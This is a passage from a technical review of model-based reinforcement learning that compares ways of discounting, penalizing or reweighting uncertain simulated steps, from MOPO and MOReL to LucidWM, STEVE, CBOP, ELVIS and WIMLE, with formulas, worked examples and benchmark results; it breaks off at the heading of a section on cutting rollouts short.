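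They therefore let nature choose only among neighbouring states, meaning those that some action can reach in one step. min V is then the lowest value among these neighbours, so a square beside the cliff counts as more dangerous than one far from it. This is a more realistic fallback value for a doubtful step. But Hwang and Hong's basic algorithm learns which states are neighbours from the transitions it has observed. Its list of neighbours is likely to be incomplete where the agent has little experience, which is where the fallback value matters most.

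### A penalty proportional to the stakes

A planner can also get the same value by leaving the discount alone and lowering the reward. If c = 1 − u, then

r + γ(1 − u)·E V(s′) = (r − γu·E V(s′)) + γ·E V(s′).

The right-hand side is the ordinary value of an action with its reward reduced by γu·E V(s′). The confidence discount therefore acts as a penalty equal to the doubt, u, times the discounted expected value of the next state. With γ = 0.99, a doubt of 0.1 lowers the action's value by 9.9 points when the next state is worth 100, and by about 0.1 points when it is worth 1.

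MOPO, an offline method published in 2020, subtracts a penalty that does not depend on the future. It replaces each simulated reward r with r − λu, where λ is a constant the designer chooses. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this penalty with the way MOReL cuts off unknown pairs. The table applies both approaches to plans A and B from the earlier example, with γ = 1 and λ = 10.

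| Version of the example | A, discount | B, discount | A, penalty | B, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 4.80 | 3.80 | 4.20 | 2.40 |
| All rewards multiplied by 10 | 48.04 | 38.03 | 49.20 | 74.40 |
| B's large doubt moved to its fourth transition | 4.80 | 5.65 | 4.20 | 2.40 |
| Rewards turned into costs | −4.80 | −3.80 | −5.80 | −13.60 |

Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the order under the discount, but it reverses the order under the fixed penalty unless the designer also multiplies λ by 10. The fixed penalty also ignores whether B collects a reward before or after its doubtful transition. It has an advantage when rewards are negative, because doubt still lowers the score. Adding a constant to every reward can change how the discount orders plans of equal length, but not how the fixed penalty orders them.

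The discount is too small for some gambles. Suppose the model gives an action a 1% chance of leading to a state worth 100 and a 99% chance of leading to a state worth nothing. The average is 1. If the model could be wrong about 1% of the probability, the good outcome may be impossible and the real average may be zero. But a confidence discount with u = 0.01 lowers the value only from 1 to 0.99, because it reduces every outcome's value by the same proportion.

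A fixed penalty can cover this case. Moving a share u of the probability from some next states to others lowers the average value by at most u times the gap between the highest and lowest state values. If λ equals γ times that gap, the penalty is at least as large as the loss from any such error. With values between 0 and 100 and γ close to 1, it subtracts a full point from the gamble. But it also subtracts two points whenever the uncertainty is 0.02, even near the end of a task, when the agent has only three points left to earn and the discount would subtract 0.06.

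Benchmark results don't show which approach is better. On twelve standard data sets, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO. MOPO scored higher on all four data sets for a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, and MOReL scored higher on the other eight. They took MOPO's scores from the MOPO paper, and the two systems differ in more than their penalties, so the gap may have other causes.

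### A shorter planning horizon

The last reading treats the discount as regularization, the practice of limiting how closely a learner fits its data so that it doesn't fit the noise. Jiang and colleagues studied this for planning in 2015. According to a summary by Rathnam and colleagues, an agent that plans with a discount lower than the task's true one often finds a policy that performs better even at the true discount. Fewer policies can be optimal under a lower discount, so the planner has less room to exploit the model's errors. The benefit is larger when the model is learned from less data.

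Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, find a related effect in training a critic. A common method, temporal-difference learning, changes the critic's estimate V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s). Let γₑ be the true discount and γ a lower one. Multiplying the expression by γₑ/γ gives

(γₑ/γ)·r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)·V(s).

The first three terms are the update for the true discount, except that the reward is larger. The last term pulls V(s) toward zero and is about 4% of V(s) when γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.95. It limits large estimates, which may be large only by chance.

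In tests on small random grids, Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount could greatly reduce the critic's error when data was scarce, but it helped less when the data covered the states unevenly. Their formula suggests a reason. A state's estimate moves toward zero only when that state appears in the data, so rarely visited states get little regularization and unvisited states get none.

A global discount in planning is ambiguous in a similar way. Rathnam and colleagues prove that lowering the discount from γ to γ(1 − ε) gives the same optimal policy as keeping γ and mixing the model's predictions with any fixed distribution over next states, weighted by ε. The proof follows the one for a constant R, with the average value under the fixed distribution replacing min V. The same lower discount could therefore represent a chance that the task ends, that an adversary picks the worst next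 state, or that the next state is random.

Statisticians use the same kind of mixture to combine data with a prior, a belief held before seeing the data. They can express the strength of a prior as a number of imaginary observations. If the agent has tried an action n times in a state and the prior counts as α imaginary tries, the data gets a weight of n/(n + α). A lower discount gives the data the same weight everywhere, so matching it with a prior requires α to grow in proportion to n. The table compares a discount lowered from 0.99 to 0.9 with a prior worth 10 tries.

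| Real tries | Imaginary tries implied by the lower discount | Weight on data, lower discount | Weight on data, prior of 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

With the lower discount, the agent gives equal weight to an action it has tried 10 times and one it has tried 1,000 times. With the fixed prior, it gives the first action much less weight. The fixed prior's weight for an action tried n times, n/(n + 10), could serve as a step confidence. It equals 1/(1 + λu), one of the maps from doubt to confidence described earlier, with u = 1/n and λ = 10.

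Using these weights as a discount brings back the condition from the robust reading. The prior's share of the prediction now varies between actions, so the average value under the prior no longer adds the same amount to every action's score. The planner can leave that average out only if it is zero. Otherwise it has to add it as a fallback value.

Under this reading, the best step confidence is the one that leads to the best policies, and it depends on the task and the amount of data. It doesn't have to equal the probability that a prediction is right. A designer who tunes λ until the agent performs well is using the discount as regularization. The resulting score may rank plans well without being a lower bound on their returns.

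The evidence for adjusting the discount separately for each action is mixed. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, expected a global discount to do worse than a prior when some actions had much more data than others, but their tests on three small tasks did not clearly show this. In the 2024 paper, a prior of fixed strength did better than a global discount across the test environments. More accurate transition probabilities did not consistently lead to better policies in the 2021 tests, so a confidence that improves the model's predictions may not improve the agent's choices.

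## How does a working system carry doubt along a rollout?

LucidWM, which Wen and colleagues published in September 2026, is the most direct implementation of the carried-confidence score. Its formula for the confidence of each step is close to n/(n + α), the weight that n real tries receive against a prior worth α imaginary ones. An agent cannot count its tries for every possible camera image, so LucidWM replaces n with a quantity called evidence, which its neural network computes. It multiplies the step confidences along each rollout and uses the product both to train the agent and to choose actions.

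### From evidence to doubt

LucidWM modifies existing world models whose latent states consist of categorical variables. In DreamerV3, the agent that Wen and colleagues used for most of their tests, each state has 32 variables, and each variable takes one of 32 values. To predict the next state, the network outputs a raw score for every value of every variable. DreamerV3 turns these scores into probabilities and then mixes in 1% of a uniform distribution so that no value has zero probability.

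LucidWM treats the same scores as amounts of evidence. A smooth function makes each score positive, and the sum over all the values of a variable is the total evidence S. The doubt is then

u = W/(W + S),

where W is the weight of the prior, set to 2 for most of the models. Without any evidence the doubt is 1, and it falls toward a minimum of 0.01 as S grows. The formula comes from subjective logic, Audun Jøsang's theory of reasoning with probabilities that rest on different amounts of evidence.

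Suppose a variable has three possible values, and the agent has taken the same action in the same situation eight times. The first value followed six times, the second twice and the third never. S is 8, so the doubt is 2/10 = 0.2. The prediction gives 80% of its weight to the observed frequencies and spreads the other 20% evenly, so the three probabilities are 67%, 27% and 7%. By the same formula, DreamerV3's fixed 1% is equivalent to 198 units of evidence for every transition, including those the agent has never experienced.

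If the agent kept a table with a separate entry for each combination of situation and action, S would equal the number of times it had tried that combination. A robot may have held a glass and opened its gripper many times, but if it has never opened the gripper while holding a glass, that combination has a doubt of 1.

The doubt of a whole transition is the average of its variables' doubts, which can hide a high doubt in one of them. If one variable out of 32 has a doubt of 1 and the others have 0.01, the average is only 0.04. This matters if that variable records whether the robot is holding the cube.

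### Why the prediction does not reveal the evidence

Different amounts of evidence can produce the same prediction. Each of the three cases in the table gives probabilities of 67%, 27% and 7%. The last column shows the expected squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true ones, if the evidence is what it appears to be.

| Total evidence | Evidence for each value | Doubt | Expected squared error |
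|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6, 2, 0 | 0.20 | 0.044 |
| 18 | 12.7, 4.7, 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 198 | 132.7, 52.7, 12.7 | 0.01 | 0.0024 |

The entropy of the prediction (how evenly it spreads probability over the possible values) is the same in all three rows, as is any other measure computed from the prediction alone. Ordinary training can't separate the rows either, because it scores only how well the prediction matches what happened, and all three predictions are equally good. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for a wide class of networks that output evidence.

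LucidWM therefore adds a penalty to the training objective. For a given prediction, the penalty grows with the total evidence, so training favours the smallest total that can produce the prediction, which is 8 in the example. With less evidence, the doubt would exceed 0.2 and the prior alone would give the third value more than 7%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the doubt settles at about 0.24, slightly higher than the count gives. For a combination the agent has never tried, only the penalty applies, so the doubt goes to 1.

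The match with the count depends on the third value never having occurred in the example. Consider a variable with two values, red and green, and a traffic light that was red on four mornings and green on four. The count gives a doubt of 0.2. But the prior alone predicts 50% for each colour, so the smallest total that fits is zero, and the penalty pushes the doubt to 1. The doubt would still be 1 after a thousand evenly split mornings. Wen and colleagues' proof includes this case, and they note that the method errs toward doubt when every value has occurred, so it treats some aleatoric uncertainty as a reason for distrust. The problem is smaller with 32 values per variable, because an even split between two of them leaves the other thirty with almost no probability, and the doubt can then fall as the data grows.

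These results treat each combination of situation and action separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on familiar combinations also changes the evidence for unfamiliar ones, and only experiments can show whether the doubt rises where it should. In earlier work on networks of this type, Jürgens and colleagues conclude that their uncertainty is meaningful only for ranking one input against another. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, find that such networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs than as measures of uncertainty. A ranking is enough to flag unfamiliar inputs, but a planner that multiplies confidences along a rollout also depends on their size.

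When a real observation arrives, LucidWM adds its evidence to the prediction's. If the observation contributes four units for the first value in the example, the evidence becomes 10, 2 and 0, and the doubt falls to 0.14. An observation therefore never raises the doubt, even when it is surprising. Four units for the third value, which had never occurred before, would also lower the doubt to 0.14.

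### Why the state forgets doubt and the return does not

During a rollout no observations arrive. One way to keep track of doubt would be to attach it to the simulated state and update it at every step. Subjective logic has a rule for this, called deduction. If uₖ is the doubt of transition k, and ũₖ is the doubt attached to the state it leads to, then

ũₖ = (1 − ũₖ₋₁)·uₖ + ũₖ₋₁·dₖ,

where dₖ is the doubt the next state would have if nothing at all were known about the previous one. Rearranging gives ũₖ = uₖ + (dₖ − uₖ)·ũₖ₋₁. The difference dₖ − uₖ therefore determines how much earlier doubt survives a step. In a world model trained on cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, Wen and colleagues found a median difference of 0.009. Less than 1% of the earlier doubt gets through each step.

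In one example, an eight-step rollout goes outside the agent's experience at steps 3 and 4, where the doubt u is 0.40. At every other step, u is at its minimum of 0.01. LucidWM divides 1 − u by 0.99, which gives a step confidence of 0.61 at steps 3 and 4 and 1 elsewhere.

| Simulated step | Doubt of the transition | Doubt attached to the state | Carried confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
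| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

By step 5 the doubt attached to the state is back to about 0.01. The deduction measures how well experience supports the step from the simulated state, but it barely reflects whether the agent would really have reached that state. The running product does reflect this, because every later factor multiplies what is left after steps 3 and 4. On the cheetah robot, the doubt attached to the state was the same after fifteen steps as after one.

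A driving experiment shows that simulated states can also lose information about the environment. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam trained a classifier to detect obstacles from a world model's internal state. On states that included the latest camera image, it scored 0.85 on the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but on simulated states its score fell steadily, to 0.71 after 15 steps. Ensemble disagreement, which the planner used to measure epistemic uncertainty, scored 0.52 as an obstacle detector, barely above chance. The experiment used a single training run and measured the loss of information about obstacles rather than about uncertainty, but it is another reason not to rely on simulated states to preserve the information a planner needs.

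### Learning with the critic, choosing with zero

LucidWM uses carried confidence in two places, with a different fallback value in each. The first is training. DreamerV3 trains its policy and critic on rollouts, and at every simulated step it bases 95% of the future return on the rest of the rollout and 5% on the critic's estimate. LucidWM multiplies the 95% by the step confidence:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λcₜ₊₁)·v(sₜ₊₁) + λcₜ₊₁·Rₜ₊₁], with λ = 0.95.

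In the eight-step example, the share of the training target that comes from the full rollout falls from 70% to 26%. Most of the difference goes to targets that stop at step 3 or 4 and use the critic's estimate from there.

Wen and colleagues prove that this reweighting doesn't change what the critic eventually learns. If the critic already gives the correct value for every state in the simulated world, its estimate equals the average value of the rest of a rollout, so how the target divides its weight between the two doesn't matter. The correct values for the simulated world therefore remain the only stable solution whatever the confidences are, and the confidences affect only how fast the critic reaches that solution.

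The proof implies that the discount doesn't make a fully trained critic more cautious. If the world model wrongly predicts that a missed cube will attach to the robot's arm, a critic trained only on rollouts still converges to the values that would be correct if the cube did attach. A second part of the theorem concerns the real world, but it assumes that the critic's values are already correct there. Under that assumption, the error in the training target is at most the sum of the model's one-step errors, each multiplied by its discount and by the share of the target that reaches it. In the example, errors at the first three simulated states keep their usual shares of 1, 0.95 and 0.90. At the next state the share falls from 0.86 to 0.52, and at the last from 0.70 to 0.26. Lowering confidence can make the target less accurate if the critic is less accurate than the model.

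When choosing between plans, LucidWM counts the share that the discount removes as zero. Suppose the eight-step rollout earns 1 point before each transition, γ = 1, and the critic correctly predicts one point for every remaining step. The training target is still 8, because the critic's prediction replaces exactly what the discount removes. The planning score is 3 + 0.61 + 4 × 0.37, or about 5.1. The agent can therefore learn that the simulated path is worth 8 and still prefer a well-supported path worth 6.

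### Does the doubt follow experience?

Wen and colleagues tested LucidWM on four world models: DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer, EMERALD and OC-STORM. The first two use recurrent networks and the other two use transformers. They compared LucidWM's measure of doubt with seventeen others, including entropy, distance from the training data and disagreement between several models. Most of the measures that require extra networks or repeated predictions need more computation than LucidWM, which computes its measure while making the prediction.

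In the first test, they trained agents in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened the room and compared each measure's values there with its values in familiar places. The table gives AUROC scores, averaged over five training runs. A score below 0.5 means the measure rates the new room as more familiar than the old ones.

| World model | LucidWM's doubt | Entropy | Best of the other measures |
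|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

LucidWM's doubt scored highest on all four, although on OC-STORM its lead over entropy was small. Applying its formula to the unmodified DreamerV3 gave only 0.24, so the changes to training matter as well as the formula. But the test used only one new room, which seems to have been unusual. The error in reconstructing the camera image scored between 0.05 and 0.09 on the three models that allow it, so the new room was nearly always easier to reconstruct than the familiar ones. A room full of unfamiliar detail might produce a different ranking.

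The second test replaced the planned actions in a rollout with random ones and recorded how much each measure rose. LucidWM's doubt had the largest relative increase in all sixteen combinations of world model and task. The margin ranged from 1.15 times against 1.14 for R2-Dreamer in Crafter to clear leads such as 3.67 against 2.58 for EMERALD on the cheetah robot. Adding a constant to a measure shrinks its relative increase without changing which rollouts it flags, so these figures don't show how well each measure separates good rollouts from bad ones.

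On the cheetah robot, LucidWM's measure of doubt crossed its alarm threshold before each of twenty consecutive falls, by a median of four steps. The entropy of the same predictions never raised an alarm. These results don't measure how often the alarm goes off when no fall follows.

The doubt also shrinks as the agent learns, but much more slowly than the error. In one run on the same robot, between 48,000 and 180,000 steps of experience, the one-step prediction error fell by a factor of about 25, while the one-step doubt only halved, from 0.194 to 0.093. At 180,000 steps, the average doubt over a simulated rollout was 0.096. If every step had that doubt, the carried confidence would be about 26% after fifteen steps.

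Such low values also occur in ordinary situations. In thirty Crafter rollouts that started from calm scenes, the median carried confidence was 0.42 after six steps, equivalent to an extra discount factor of about 0.87 per step. In one rollout where lava appeared in the real game but not in the simulation, carried confidence fell to 0.16 over the same six steps. Confidence therefore fell further in the dangerous rollout than it typically did in the calm ones, but it fell enough in both cases to shorten the planning horizon considerably.

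### Which simulated steps to keep

The most direct test of carried confidence is whether it is lowest where the simulation is most wrong. Wen and colleagues simulated 15 steps from each of 480 real states per run and compared the predictions with what happened. They then ranked all the simulated steps by carried confidence, dropped the lowest fifth and measured how much the average error fell.

Errors grow with depth, the number of steps since the last real state, and carried confidence can only fall with depth. A rule that drops the latest steps therefore does well without any measure of doubt. On three robot tasks it removed about as much error as carried confidence did, and so did entropy. To find out what the measures add, Wen and colleagues also ranked the steps separately at each depth, comparing all the fifth steps with one another, for example. These are the averages over ten runs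 on four robot tasks:

| Ranking within each depth by | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Carried confidence over the whole rollout | 11.0% |
| Confidence multiplied over the last two steps | 9.3% |
| Doubt of the single step | 6.8% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 3.6% |
| Depth | 0.0% |

Filtering by carried confidence removed some error within each depth on all ten runs. It also worked better than filtering by the doubt of the single step, because a step's error depends on the steps before it as well as on its own support. This is the best evidence in the paper for multiplying confidences along the rollout. When all depths were ranked together for the cheetah robot controlled from camera images, dropping the least trusted fifth of predictions removed 18.7% of the error using only the latest step's confidence and 31.5% using all fifteen steps, though part of that increase comes from depth alone.

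The gain is still moderate. A designer who only wants to avoid the worst errors could get much of the benefit by shortening every rollout. Carrying confidence forward also lets the system distinguish a reliable fifteenth step from an unreliable one, which matters when some plans stay within the agent's experience much longer than others.

### Acting on the doubt

After training, Wen and colleagues repainted the deep half of a dead end in the maze without moving any walls, then ran the trained agent twice from the same starting conditions. In one run the agent ignored its doubt. In the other it followed a rule called a veto. If the doubt stayed above an alarm threshold for three frames, the agent turned around and then continued with its usual policy. The two runs were identical until step 24, when the veto took effect. With the veto, the agent reached its goal, a piece of armour, at step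 190. Without it, the agent circled in the repainted area until step 262 and reached the armour at step 362.

This result comes from one pair of runs, and the rule is a hard threshold that does not compare simulated plans. The rule helped here because the unfamiliar place was a dead end. If Wen and colleagues had repainted the corridor that led to the armour, the same rule might have turned the agent away from the shortest route. The evidence that the alarm responds to changes in the maze is stronger. On two altered maps the rule took effect 145 times, 143 of them inside a changed room. However, 127 of them were in the newly opened room, and an agent that turns back each time learns little about what that room contains.

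The Crafter experiment, in which the agent chose among eight simulated 15-step futures at every step, comes closer to planning with the score J. Its score was a variant of J that also multiplied the weight by 0.95 at every simulated step, and the baseline used the 0.95 without the carried confidence. With carried confidence, deaths fell from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps, or from about 204 to 190 in total over 50 runs of 1,000 steps each. The median life grew from 236 to 253 steps. Both differences were statistically significant, though the difference in deaths only narrowly (p = 0.041, compared with p = 0.0016 for length of life).

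Part of this modest gain may come from a shorter planning horizon rather than from recognizing doubtful plans. Carried confidence falls quickly even in calm scenes, so the agent that used it planned over a shorter horizon. A third agent with a steeper fixed discount, matched to the average carried confidence, would show how much of the gain comes from the shorter horizon alone.

LucidWM also learned Crafter faster than the DreamerV3 agent it was built on. It reached an average return of 8 after 350,000 steps, compared with 960,000 for DreamerV3. At the end of training, its Crafter score was 15.6%, against 9.0% for DreamerV3. The score combines the success rates for 22 achievements, such as placing a table, and gives extra weight to rare ones. But 9.0% is low for DreamerV3. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, list a published score of 14.5% for it after a million steps, and their own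 variant reached 16.2%. The protocols differ. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced Crafter, counts all training episodes, while Wen and colleagues counted only the last 100 evaluation episodes. Agents usually play better late in training, so this difference should raise Wen and colleagues' scores and probably doesn't explain the low baseline.

The learning result also can't isolate the effect of carried confidence, because the comparison with DreamerV3 tests several changes together. LucidWM changes how the network forms predictions and takes in observations, adds the penalty on evidence, and reweights the training target. On a walking task, varying the weight of the penalty by a factor of about 30 left the return between 924 and 949. The method is therefore easy to tune there, but the task may not depend much on doubt. As of early December 2026, no other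 group appears to have published a replication of LucidWM or a reply to it.

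## How do other methods weight or cut off doubtful simulated steps?

LucidWM's planning score multiplies simulated rewards by the carried confidence, so a doubtful step lowers the score of any plan with rewards after it. Most other systems use their uncertainty estimates elsewhere: to set how far ahead a training target looks, to set how strongly the agent learns from a simulated transition, or to stop the simulation. All of these uses can limit the damage from bad predictions, but only some make the agent less likely to choose a doubtful plan.

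### Averaging over rollout lengths

The simplest training target for a critic adds the reward from one real transition to the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. With a world model, the agent can simulate further steps from that state before applying the critic's estimate. More simulated steps make the target depend more on the model and less on the critic.

The best number of steps varies from task to task. Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, note that an earlier method used ten simulated steps for the HalfCheetah robot but only three for a two-legged walker. Their own method, STEVE, computes a target for every number of steps from 0 to H and averages the results. If Tᵢ is the target with i simulated steps and σᵢ² is its variance, the combined target is

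T = Σ wᵢTᵢ, with wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²).

To estimate the variances, they train several transition models, reward predictors and critics, and compute each Tᵢ with every combination. The weights come from minimizing the expected squared error of the average:

1. This error is the square of the average's bias plus its variance.
2. If the errors of the different targets are independent, the variance is Σ wᵢ²σᵢ².
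3. Buckman and colleagues leave out the bias, so only this sum remains.
4. The weights must add up to 1. At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one target to another cannot lower the sum, so 2wᵢσᵢ² must be the same for every target. Each weight is therefore proportional to 1/σᵢ².

If the targets with zero, one and two simulated steps have variances of 4, 1 and 4, their weights are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first simulated reward appears in the last two targets, so it counts for 5/6 of its value, while the second counts for 1/6. STEVE therefore resembles a confidence discount with the critic's estimate as the fallback value. If the models disagree at an early step, their later rewards will usually differ too, because each model simulates its own trajectory.

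However, the weights depend only on the variances' relative sizes. If all three were a hundred times larger, the weights would be the same, so STEVE doesn't lower its estimate when all three are large.

Leaving out the bias is a more serious problem, because a planner can exploit an error that all the models share. Suppose the true value of the situation is 10 for the robot that misses its grasp. The target without simulation averages 10, with a variance of 4. Every model in the ensemble predicts that the cube attaches to the arm, so the simulated target averages 20, with a variance of 1. STEVE gives the simulated target a weight of 80%, so the combined target averages 18. With the bias included, the best weight would be about 4%. Buckman and colleagues say they could not find a reliable way to estimate the bias. They also ignore correlations between the targets, because early tests suggested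 that this saved a lot of computation and reduced performance only slightly.

In a small test environment with a perfect model, STEVE and the fixed-length method both learned the correct values with a fifth of the data ordinary critic training needed. With a noisy model, the fixed-length method diverged, while STEVE needed half as much data as ordinary training. On the hardest control tasks, including a simulated humanoid, STEVE was the only method compared that made significant progress within five million frames.

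### Adding a margin for uncertainty

An offline agent cannot test its estimates against new experience, so overestimates are more dangerous. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, adapt STEVE's approach to this setting. Their method, CBOP, treats each target as a noisy measurement of the same unknown value. If the errors follow a bell curve and no value is more plausible than another beforehand, the best estimate is the same weighted average that STEVE uses. CBOP then subtracts a margin:

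T = μ − ψσ, with 1/σ² = Σ 1/σᵢ².

Here μ is the weighted average, σ is its standard deviation, and ψ sets the degree of caution. With variances of 4, 1 and 4, σ is about 0.82, so ψ = 2 lowers the target by about 1.6. This deliberate pessimism can change which action the agent prefers. It also seems necessary, because the value estimates diverged without it on data from a one-legged hopping robot that had moved at random.

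The formula for σ again assumes independent errors, even though the targets share models and many rewards. With eleven targets of equal variance, this assumption makes σ 70% smaller than the standard deviation of any one target. A larger ψ can compensate for this on average, but a moderate margin corrects little of a large shared bias. In the missed-grasp example, σ is about 0.9, so ψ = 2 lowers the target from 18 to about 16, while the true value is 10.

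On a standard offline benchmark, CBOP's scores were 116% higher than MOPO's and 23% higher than MOReL's, and it had the best known results on 11 of 18 data sets. Jeong and colleagues also tracked the average number of simulated steps behind each target on the hopping robot. The number was high at first, when the critic had learned almost nothing, and fell as the critic improved. How much an agent should rely on simulated steps therefore depends on how good the critic is as well as how good the model is.

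### Letting critics set the look-ahead

STEVE and CBOP use their averages only to train the critic. Du, Song and colleagues, in *ELVIS*, use one return both for training and for scoring candidate plans. At every simulated step it mixes the critics' estimate with the rest of the rollout:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λₜ)·μₜ₊₁ + λₜ·Gₜ₊₁].

Here μ is the average estimate from an ensemble of critics. The formula is the same as LucidWM's training target, except that λₜ replaces the product of a constant and the step confidence. The λ values therefore multiply along the rollout in the same way. ELVIS computes them as

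λₜ = λ_max − (λ_max − λ_min) × norm(μₜ + βσₜ),

where σₜ is the critics' disagreement about the simulated state, β is a constant, and norm rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

Disagreement among the critics therefore shortens the look-ahead, but so does a high average estimate. Suppose β = 1, and the critics value one state at 100 with a spread of 1 and another at 20 with a spread of 10. The sums are 101 and 30, so the planner relies less on simulation beyond the first state, even though the critics agree much more closely about that state. Only a β of about 9 or more would reverse this. Du and colleagues designed the rule this way so that the planner relies on the critics, instead of simulating further, once a rollout reaches a state that looks valuable or informative.

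The critics' spread also measures uncertainty about a state's value, not about the step that led to it. After the missed grasp, the critics may give similar values for holding a cube, so ELVIS would have little basis for treating the plan as doubtful.

Du and colleagues compared ELVIS with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, another system that plans with a learned model, on 14 simulated control tasks with camera images. ELVIS came first or second on every task. Plans of 15 steps did much better than plans of 5, and replacing the varying λ with a fixed one greatly lowered the average score. But fixing λ removes both the critics' average and their disagreement from the rule, so this test can't show which of the two helped.

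They also trained the three systems in simulation to spray sand evenly over a surface, then ran them on a real robot without further training. Dust hid parts of the surface from the camera. Over five trials each, the average roughness was 2.2 mm for ELVIS, 9.3 mm for DreamerV3 and 16.3 mm for TD-MPC2. However, the systems differ in several ways. TD-MPC2 has only a short memory of past images, which is a handicap when dust blocks the view, and DreamerV3 does not plan when it acts.

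### Weighting training samples

An agent that trains on simulated transitions can also learn less from the doubtful ones. WIMLE, the method of Aghabozorgi and colleagues, multiplies the critic's squared error on each simulated transition by a weight:

loss = w × [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]², with w = 1/(σ + 1).

Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the return after action a in state s. Real transitions have a weight of 1. For simulated ones, σ is the spread among predictions from seven world models. Each model makes several random predictions, so σ includes aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty.

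As with LucidWM's training target, the weight w changes how fast the critic learns a value, but not which value it learns. Each update closes part of the gap between the estimate and the target, and w shrinks that part. The estimate settles when the average gap is zero, whatever the weight. Suppose the estimate starts at 0, every simulated target is 10, and an update with full weight closes 10% of the gap.

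| Updates | Estimate with w = 1 | Estimate with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

If the action's true value is 2, both estimates end up equally wrong. With enough training, the agent values a doubtful plan as highly as it would have without any weighting, so the weighting does not make the agent pessimistic about plans.

Aghabozorgi and colleagues' proof of this result assumes that all the targets for a given state and action have the same weight. When the critic trains on a mixture of real and simulated transitions, the weights can change its estimate. Suppose half the targets for an action are real and equal 2, and half are simulated and equal 10. The critic settles at 6 if all the weights are equal, and at 4.7 if the simulated targets have a weight of 0.5. But if the real targets were 10 and the simulated ones 2, the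 same weights would raise the estimate from 6 to 7.3. The weights move the estimate toward the real targets, whether those are higher or lower, and can do this only where the agent has real data for the same or similar situations.

Multiplying confidences along a rollout is also less justified in methods of this kind. Suppose the world model wrongly attaches the cube to the robot's arm and then correctly simulates carrying it. A planner should not rely on the rewards that follow the faulty grasp. But the later steps are still accurate examples of carrying a cube, so the critic can learn from each one separately.

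Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested WIMLE on 40 simulated control tasks. It solved 8 of the 14 tasks in a humanoid benchmark, while the best competing method solved 5. To isolate the effect of the weights, they set all of them to 1 on a task where a humanoid has to run. The agent learned more slowly, and early in training it could do worse than a version without a world model. With the weights, lengthening the rollouts from one step to six improved performance, and lengthening them to eight did little further harm. WIMLE's world models can represent several distinct outcomes of the same action. When the researchers replaced them with models that predict a single bell curve, the weights hardly changed during training and performance fell sharply.

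MEEE, the earlier method of Yao and colleagues, uses the weight

w = 0.5 + 1/(1 + exp(20V)),

where V is the variance of the ensemble's predictions. A variance of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.77. In tests on four simulated robots, the weighting alone did well on a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker, but poorly on a humanoid.

The full version of MEEE also uses V to encourage exploration, adding a bonus proportional to V to each action's estimated value when the agent acts in the real environment. When the agent is unsure about an action, it therefore learns more cautiously from simulating it but is more willing to try it in reality. This makes sense for an agent that can safely collect more data, because trying the action reduces epistemic uncertainty. On three of the four robots, the full version clearly outperformed MBPO, a 2019 method that trains on short rollouts of preset length.

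A method can also change how often the agent trains on a transition. *Puzzle it Out* (Sijia Li, Xinran Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of agents that learn offline. Its system, LOGO, predicts the next state in two different ways and uses the distance between the predictions as the uncertainty u. It then samples simulated transitions with a probability proportional to exp(max(C − u, 0)), where C is a constant. When u is below C, each additional unit of uncertainty makes a transition 63% less likely to be sampled.

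Li and colleagues compared this sampling with a penalty that lowers the reward of uncertain transitions. On HalfCheetah, the return was 2,805 with sampling and 2,539 with the penalty. Sampling also did better on the other two robots, although the difference for the hopping robot (1,302 against 1,133) was within the margin of error. They suggest that a penalty worsens the error when the model already underestimates the reward. The result doesn't mean that offline agents can do without pessimism, because LOGO's learning algorithm separately lowers the estimated value of actions that the recorded data does not support.

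### Cutting rollouts short

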